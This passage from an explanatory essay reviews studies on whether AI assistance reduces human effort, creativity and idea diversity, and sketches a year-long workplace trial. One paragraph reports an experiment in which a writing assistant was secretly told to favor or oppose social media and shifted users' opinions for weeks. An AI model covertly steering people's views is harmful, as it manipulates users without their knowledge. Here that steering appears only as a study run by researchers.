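Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, a summary by the same researchers, describes the effects as similar in both countries, but according to the full paper, the drop in effort came mainly from the Dutch sample. Nikolova and colleagues also cite an opposite result from Abel and Johnson (2025), whose participants typed about 19% more words in a transcription task after reading a story labeled as AI-written. Transcribing takes persistence but no ideas, so both results could be right.

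Participants in the slogan experiment judged finished work and never used an AI system, so the result applies best when AI creates and people review. It also gives a modest reason to ask people for their ideas before they see the AI's. Brookings recommends making each person's contribution visible and giving people real responsibility for the final product.

### A campaign under two sets of goals

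Suppose a city health department wants a short video that persuades people to drink more water. It can use AI for most of the work but has some staff time available. The table shows weighted scores calculated from the averages in the story experiment. At equal weights, 0.1 of diversity counts as much as one point of creativity. Scores can be compared only within a column, and the story results may not apply to videos.

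| Human role | Diversity weight 0.1 | Diversity weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.83 | 4.41 |
| Reviewing | 5.01 | 4.05 |
| Revising | 4.49 | 4.33 |

A weight of 0.1 suits a department that will show one video everywhere and only wants to avoid closely copying another city's. The AI plans, drafts and revises the script, and an employee reviews it twice. Because the AI in the story experiment ignored much of its reviewers' advice, the employee should check that each important comment led to a change. This takes little staff time, but the employee may not find it very rewarding.

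A weight of 0.4 suits a department that will try 24 videos in different neighborhoods and then pay to show the most effective one across the city. Each of 24 employees writes a plan before seeing any AI ideas. One might follow a bus driver who avoids drinking because there is nowhere to stop, while another shows a grandmother bribing her grandchildren with striped straws. The AI asks each employee questions about the plan and then writes the script, with instructions to keep the characters and events. The employee checks that the script has kept them.

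The department could also have the AI write some plans from the viewpoint of invented residents, since random personas did as well as problems supplied by people in the product study. If the videos made from these plans do equally well in the neighborhoods, the department can save its employees' time in the next campaign.

Planning leads revising by only 0.08 in the last column. If human-revised scripts scored 4.7 for creativity instead of 4.54, revising would lead. Before assigning 24 employees to either role, the department could try both on a few scripts and have residents rate the results.

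## Whether people keep their ability to think differently

The health department's employees might write 24 varied plans this year but struggle to do so in five years, after AI has done much of their other creative work. The sixth premise is that people keep their ability while working this way. Doubts about it often combine three separate claims:

- Skill loss: people become worse at thinking up ideas than they used to be.
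- Lasting likeness: people's ideas remain similar to one another after they stop using AI.
- Missed practice: people don't improve as they otherwise would, because AI does the work they would have learned from.

Suppose two groups take the same tests without AI at the start and end of a year, and only one group uses AI during that year. These invented numbers show the results we would expect if each claim were true.

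| Claim | Average score, no AI | Average score, AI | Similarity of ideas, no AI | Similarity of ideas, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill loss | 50 → 50 | 50 → 42 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Missed practice | 50 → 58 | 50 → 50 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Lasting likeness | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.33 → 0.39 |

Skill loss and missed practice each leave the AI group eight points behind, so researchers can't distinguish between these causes by testing people only at the end. Lasting similarity between people's ideas doesn't affect the average scores.

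### A week with ChatGPT and a test a month later

Most experiments on AI and creativity last an hour or less. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues followed 61 university students for a week and tested them again a month later. Each day, the students had three minutes for an Alternate Uses Task and as long as they liked to propose new features for a product, such as a virtual reality headset. From Day 2 to Day 6, 31 of them used ChatGPT 4.0 and the other 30 worked alone. Everyone worked without AI on Day 1, Day 7 and Day 30, when the task was to list uses for a sponge.

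Raters who didn't know which students had used ChatGPT scored every idea. The table shows some of the results for the Alternate Uses Task. A student's novelty score is the total across their ideas, so longer lists tend to score higher.

| Day | Novelty, worked alone | Novelty, ChatGPT group | Similarity, worked alone | Similarity, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 7.50 | 8.78 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
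| 6 (ChatGPT available) | 14.80 | 39.84 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 7 (no AI) | 13.02 | 17.60 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The ChatGPT group lost most of its advantage as soon as it could no longer use ChatGPT. According to the paper's abstract, such tools limit people's creative capability "in the long run", but losing an advantage that came from the tool is different from becoming less creative than before.

Former ChatGPT users did not score significantly lower than the other students on any measure of creativity on Day 7 or Day 30. They scored significantly higher in two cases, the usefulness of their product ideas on Day 7 and novelty on Day 30 (p = 0.038), although the paper's text says that novelty did not differ that day.

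This does not prove that people lose nothing. An experiment with 61 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.7 standard deviations or larger, so it could easily miss a moderate loss. On Day 7, for example, the usefulness scores for the Alternate Uses Task are consistent with former ChatGPT users doing anywhere from about a quarter worse to a quarter better than the others.

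The results are even weaker evidence about the effects of missed practice. Students who worked alone had five more days of thinking up their own ideas and did not outperform the others. But their extra practice at the Alternate Uses Task totaled 15 minutes, and few skills improve noticeably in that time.

The evidence that former ChatGPT users' answers stayed more alike is stronger. On Day 30, the average similarity was 0.39 among former users and 0.33 among the others, a statistically significant difference. But the gap was about twice as large as on Day 7, which is odd if it was caused by a week of ChatGPT use that had already ended. Some students may have used AI in the weeks before the Day 30 test, or during it, since it was a follow-up survey rather than a laboratory session. On a second measure, which maps the answers in two dimensions and calculates the area they cover, the groups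 did not differ on Day 7 (0.22 for both) but clearly did on Day 30 (0.15 for former users and 0.23 for the others).

The Day 30 result also comes from a single object and a small group. Thirty-one students make 465 pairs, but each student belongs to 30 of those pairs, so a few people with similar answers can raise the average. A good check would be to randomly reassign the students to the two groups thousands of times and count how often a gap this large appears by chance.

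Other research makes a lasting influence plausible. *AI与人* (Liu Xia, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes an experiment in which researchers secretly told a writing assistant to favor or oppose social media. The assistant changed what people wrote, and its influence on their opinions was still present weeks later. If millions of people use an assistant with the same slant, their opinions could become more alike. But people who adopt an assistant's opinion may still be able to think of others.

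### Ideas, strategies and the two kinds of thinking

The proposed division would give convergent thinking to AI and leave divergent thinking to people, so it matters whether AI help affects the two differently. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of thinking in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, using separate randomized experiments with 1,100 people in total. They also compared AI that supplies an answer with AI that suggests how to find one.

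In the divergent experiment, 460 people had two minutes to list uses for each of three objects, such as a tire or a shoe. Some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven strategies, and some had no help. The strategies came from SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist with steps such as substituting or combining parts. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a new object without AI. An automatic scorer trained on human ratings rated the originality of the ideas.

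The convergent experiment used the Remote Associates Test, in which people look for a word that fits with three others. For "shelf", "log" and "worm", the answer is "book". The 640 participants solved three puzzles with GPT-4o's answer, with guidance from GPT-4o or with no help. The guidance listed words associated with each of the three words in a puzzle, but didn't give the solution. After playing the game Snake for a minute, everyone tried two more puzzles alone.

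The table compares people's later unaided work with that of people who never had AI help.

| Earlier AI help | Originality of uses | Variety within a person's uses | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas or answers | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Strategies or guidance | Lower | Lower | Lower by 10.6 percentage points |

The type of help therefore mattered more than the type of thinking. In the final round, people who had seen strategies also produced more similar ideas as a group, and this similarity lasted over a period of minutes. Kumar and colleagues did not find this effect for people who had seen ideas. They also found no difference in how many ideas people listed.

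The ready-made ideas may have done so little harm partly because people ignored many of them. GPT-4o's ideas averaged 3.25 out of 5 for originality, nearly half a point more than the ideas people submitted after seeing them. A strategy is probably harder to ignore. Someone who has just combined a shoe with other objects in three ways may try the same with a bottle, and people who had seen strategies did tend to give uses more similar to their earlier ones (p = 0.052).

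These experiments can't show that strategies damage a skill. People who got strategies or guidance had more to read, and they may have been tired when the final test began a minute later. Testing them again the next day would help distinguish tiredness from a more lasting effect. Still, the puzzle result is fairly strong evidence of some short-term harm (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6 percentage points).

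The result conflicts with common advice about AI and learning. *Is AI making us dumber?* (Rosen, 2026) summarizes research suggesting that AI can weaken learning when it replaces effort, while tools that guide people may help them keep their skills. Differences in the kind of guidance could explain the conflict. Kumar and colleagues gave people a fixed list, while Maier and colleagues' questioning assistant responded to each person's own idea. But Maier and colleagues measured only ideas that people developed with the assistant, so a company can't assume that answering an assistant's questions will make employees better at working alone.

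Solving a word puzzle also differs from choosing the best of a hundred products. Liu, Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing this kind of judgment when they asked students to pick the most creative use from their own lists. On Day 7, students who had spent five days with ChatGPT picked about as well as those who had worked alone. But ChatGPT had only helped them think of uses, so this doesn't show what would happen if AI took over the choosing.

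### Persistence, confidence and enjoyment

AI could make people practice less by making them less willing to keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of randomized trials with 1,222 people. The researchers gave some of them AI help with tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, then took it away. After about ten minutes of help, these people did worse on their own and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The researchers suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers.

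These trials did not test idea generation, but giving up early could be harmful there too. The first uses for a brick that come to mind are often the ones everyone else thinks of. The human pairs in Lai and Beaty's experiment also moved further from their earlier ideas as the session went on, which they couldn't have done if they had stopped after five minutes.

Other studies measure how people feel about their own ability. Endres, Schöttl and Baisch (2026), in *When AI Sparks Less*, report from an experiment with 82 participants that AI use significantly reduced motivation, "domain-relevant skills" and "creativity-relevant skills". The paper's subtitle refers to "self-perceived creativity", and its conclusions concern people's perceptions of their own competence, so the results are better evidence that people felt less skilled than that they had become so. A single experiment is unlikely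 to have removed much of their knowledge of a subject.

People's perceptions of a task can also differ from their performance. In Kumar and colleagues' divergent thinking experiment, people who had seen AI ideas found it easier to think of their own uses in the final round, but they scored no better than people without AI. *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?* reports an experiment with 225 university students in which ChatGPT improved their creative writing but made the experience worse.

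Such feelings could still matter over time, because people who stop enjoying creative work may do less of it. To find out whether this is happening, a company would have to measure how often employees write ideas without being asked, as well as how confident they feel. In Jo and Raghavan's story trial, people with AI spent nearly as long writing as those without it (18.6 minutes compared with 20.6). But people with AI spent some of that time reading and revising its text, which may be poor practice for starting from nothing.

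### What years of use might do

Claims about long-term decline rest mostly on theory. In *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* (2026), Gupta and Shabista proposed that regular AI help weakens people's ability to produce ideas, which then makes them rely on AI more. They suggested four ways this might happen: people put less effort into finding ideas, become less comfortable with not having an answer yet, credit the AI instead of themselves, and get less practice at judging what is good. The paper contains no data on AI and creativity. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) also attributes the prediction of cumulative decline to theoretical models.

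Gupta and Shabista support their hypothesis with examples from older technologies. In one study they cite, people who used satellite navigation more over three years had steeper declines in spatial memory. The study did not assign people to use navigation, so something else could have caused both the heavier use and the steeper declines. In their calculator example, a 1986 meta-analysis found no significant harm to students' computational skills when teachers integrated calculators thoughtfully. These examples suggest that a tool can weaken a skill or leave it intact, depending partly on how people use it, but they don't show whether AI will weaken people's ability to think differently.

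Only a long trial could settle whether people keep their ability to think differently, and as of December 2026 no known randomized trial had tested people's unaided ideas after months of AI use. Even long studies that include a creativity task may measure something else. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalized language models, asked people for uses for a paperclip and offered 20 AI suggestions, half of them impossible. It counted how many of the impossible suggestions people copied, which measures reliance on AI rather than whether people could have thought of good uses themselves.

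Missed practice is especially hard to study because it may affect beginners most. The students in Liu, Zhou and colleagues' experiment grew up before ChatGPT existed, so they had already spent years thinking up ideas without it. Someone who starts using AI at eight may have no earlier level of skill to return to. A before-and-after test would show no loss, even if that person ended up less able than they would otherwise have been.

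### Writing before and after AI became common

Researchers can also compare texts from before and after ChatGPT's release, which gives them years of data from large numbers of people. Liu Xia describes an analysis of more than 400,000 scientific articles in which papers became more similar in content and style. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that an analysis of more than 880,000 texts found that AI makes writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning.

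These findings differ on whether ideas have become more alike, perhaps because they are based on different texts and measures. Neither can show that people's ideas stay alike when they work without AI, because many of the later writers probably had its help. To test what people can do alone, researchers would need supervised work from both periods, such as handwritten exam essays on the same question.

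Even comparing scores now with scores from 2021 could mislead, because a decline may have begun long before people had AI assistants. Gupta and Shabista cite a study of American students whose scores on the Torrance Tests, a widely used set of creativity tests, had been falling since 1990. Researchers would have to show that the decline sped up after 2022, and preferably that it sped up most among people who used AI most.

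People may also adapt. Liu Xia reports that growing numbers of people avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI, because they worry that readers will think a machine wrote their work. Some researchers in the report expect that this desire to be distinctive will protect culture from becoming too uniform. Nature's *AI can 'same-ify' human expression* also mentions writers who keep distinctively human styles.

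This is a good reason not to assume that today's trend will continue indefinitely. But style is much easier to change than ideas, as the college admissions essays suggested. An employee could delete every phrase that sounds like ChatGPT from a pitch for a lunchbox without coming up with a different product.

### Whether the proposed division provides enough practice

The proposed division seems well suited to preserving divergent thinking, because people have to think of ideas before they use AI. Gupta and Shabista recommend a similar rule for creative tools, based on lessons in which students estimate an answer before using a calculator. They also recommend regular creative work without AI. No evidence from long-term AI use supports either recommendation, but both at least ensure that people practice.

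The division would give people much less practice at everything that comes after the first idea. An employee who never develops a product may not learn that a dial on a lid won't survive the dishwasher, which could have led to a better idea next time. Judging ideas is also part of having them, since people discard many possibilities before writing anything down. If AI does all the checking, employees might still produce plenty of ideas, but the ideas might become less practical over time.

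Feedback from the AI could also make people's ideas more alike in a lasting way. Suppose the company's AI judge always gives high scores to space-saving products. Employees will notice, and after a year they may propose mostly space-saving products even when they work alone. They would get plenty of practice, but they would all learn the same taste. Using several judges with different standards would reduce this risk.

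A trial could test these possibilities by randomly assigning 1,000 employees from many companies to four ways of working for a year:

- People do all creative work without AI.
- AI supplies ideas, and people choose among them and develop them.
- People supply ideas, and AI develops, checks and evaluates them.
- People supply ideas, then judge them and develop one before seeing the AI's version.

With 250 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between any two groups, or a smaller one if the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. Assigning each team to a single group would prevent teammates from sharing ideas across groups, but it would require more people, because members of a team tend to be alike.

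Everyone should take supervised tests without AI at the start of the trial, every three months, and a month after it ends. The tests should include listing uses for a new object, suggesting ideas for a real product, and trying to pick the best sellers from a set of existing products. Researchers should rotate the objects and products so that each group gets each one equally often. They should also record how long people keep trying.

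If a group's scores fell below where they started, that would suggest skill loss, provided the group without AI did not also decline. If the group without AI improved while the others stayed the same, a lack of practice would be a better explanation. The trial should include many new employees because they have the most left to learn. To test whether people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI, researchers would compare how similar unaided ideas were within each group. They would then randomly reshuffle the group labels in the data to see how large a difference chance could produce.

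The proposed division would pass the test if people who worked that way produced unaided ideas as good and as varied as those of people who never used AI. If they did as well as that group at thinking of ideas but worse at picking products, the fourth group's results would show whether judging ideas before seeing the AI's version prevents the loss.

The researchers couldn't stop the group without AI from using it at home, or from reading text others had written with it. Both would make the groups more alike and could hide a real effect, so participants should at least record their AI use outside work.

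A single company can watch for a decline without running such a trial. It could ask the same employees for unaided ideas every few months, then have judges rate old and new ideas together without knowing their dates. If the ratings or the variety of ideas fell, the company would know it had a problem, but not whether AI had caused it.
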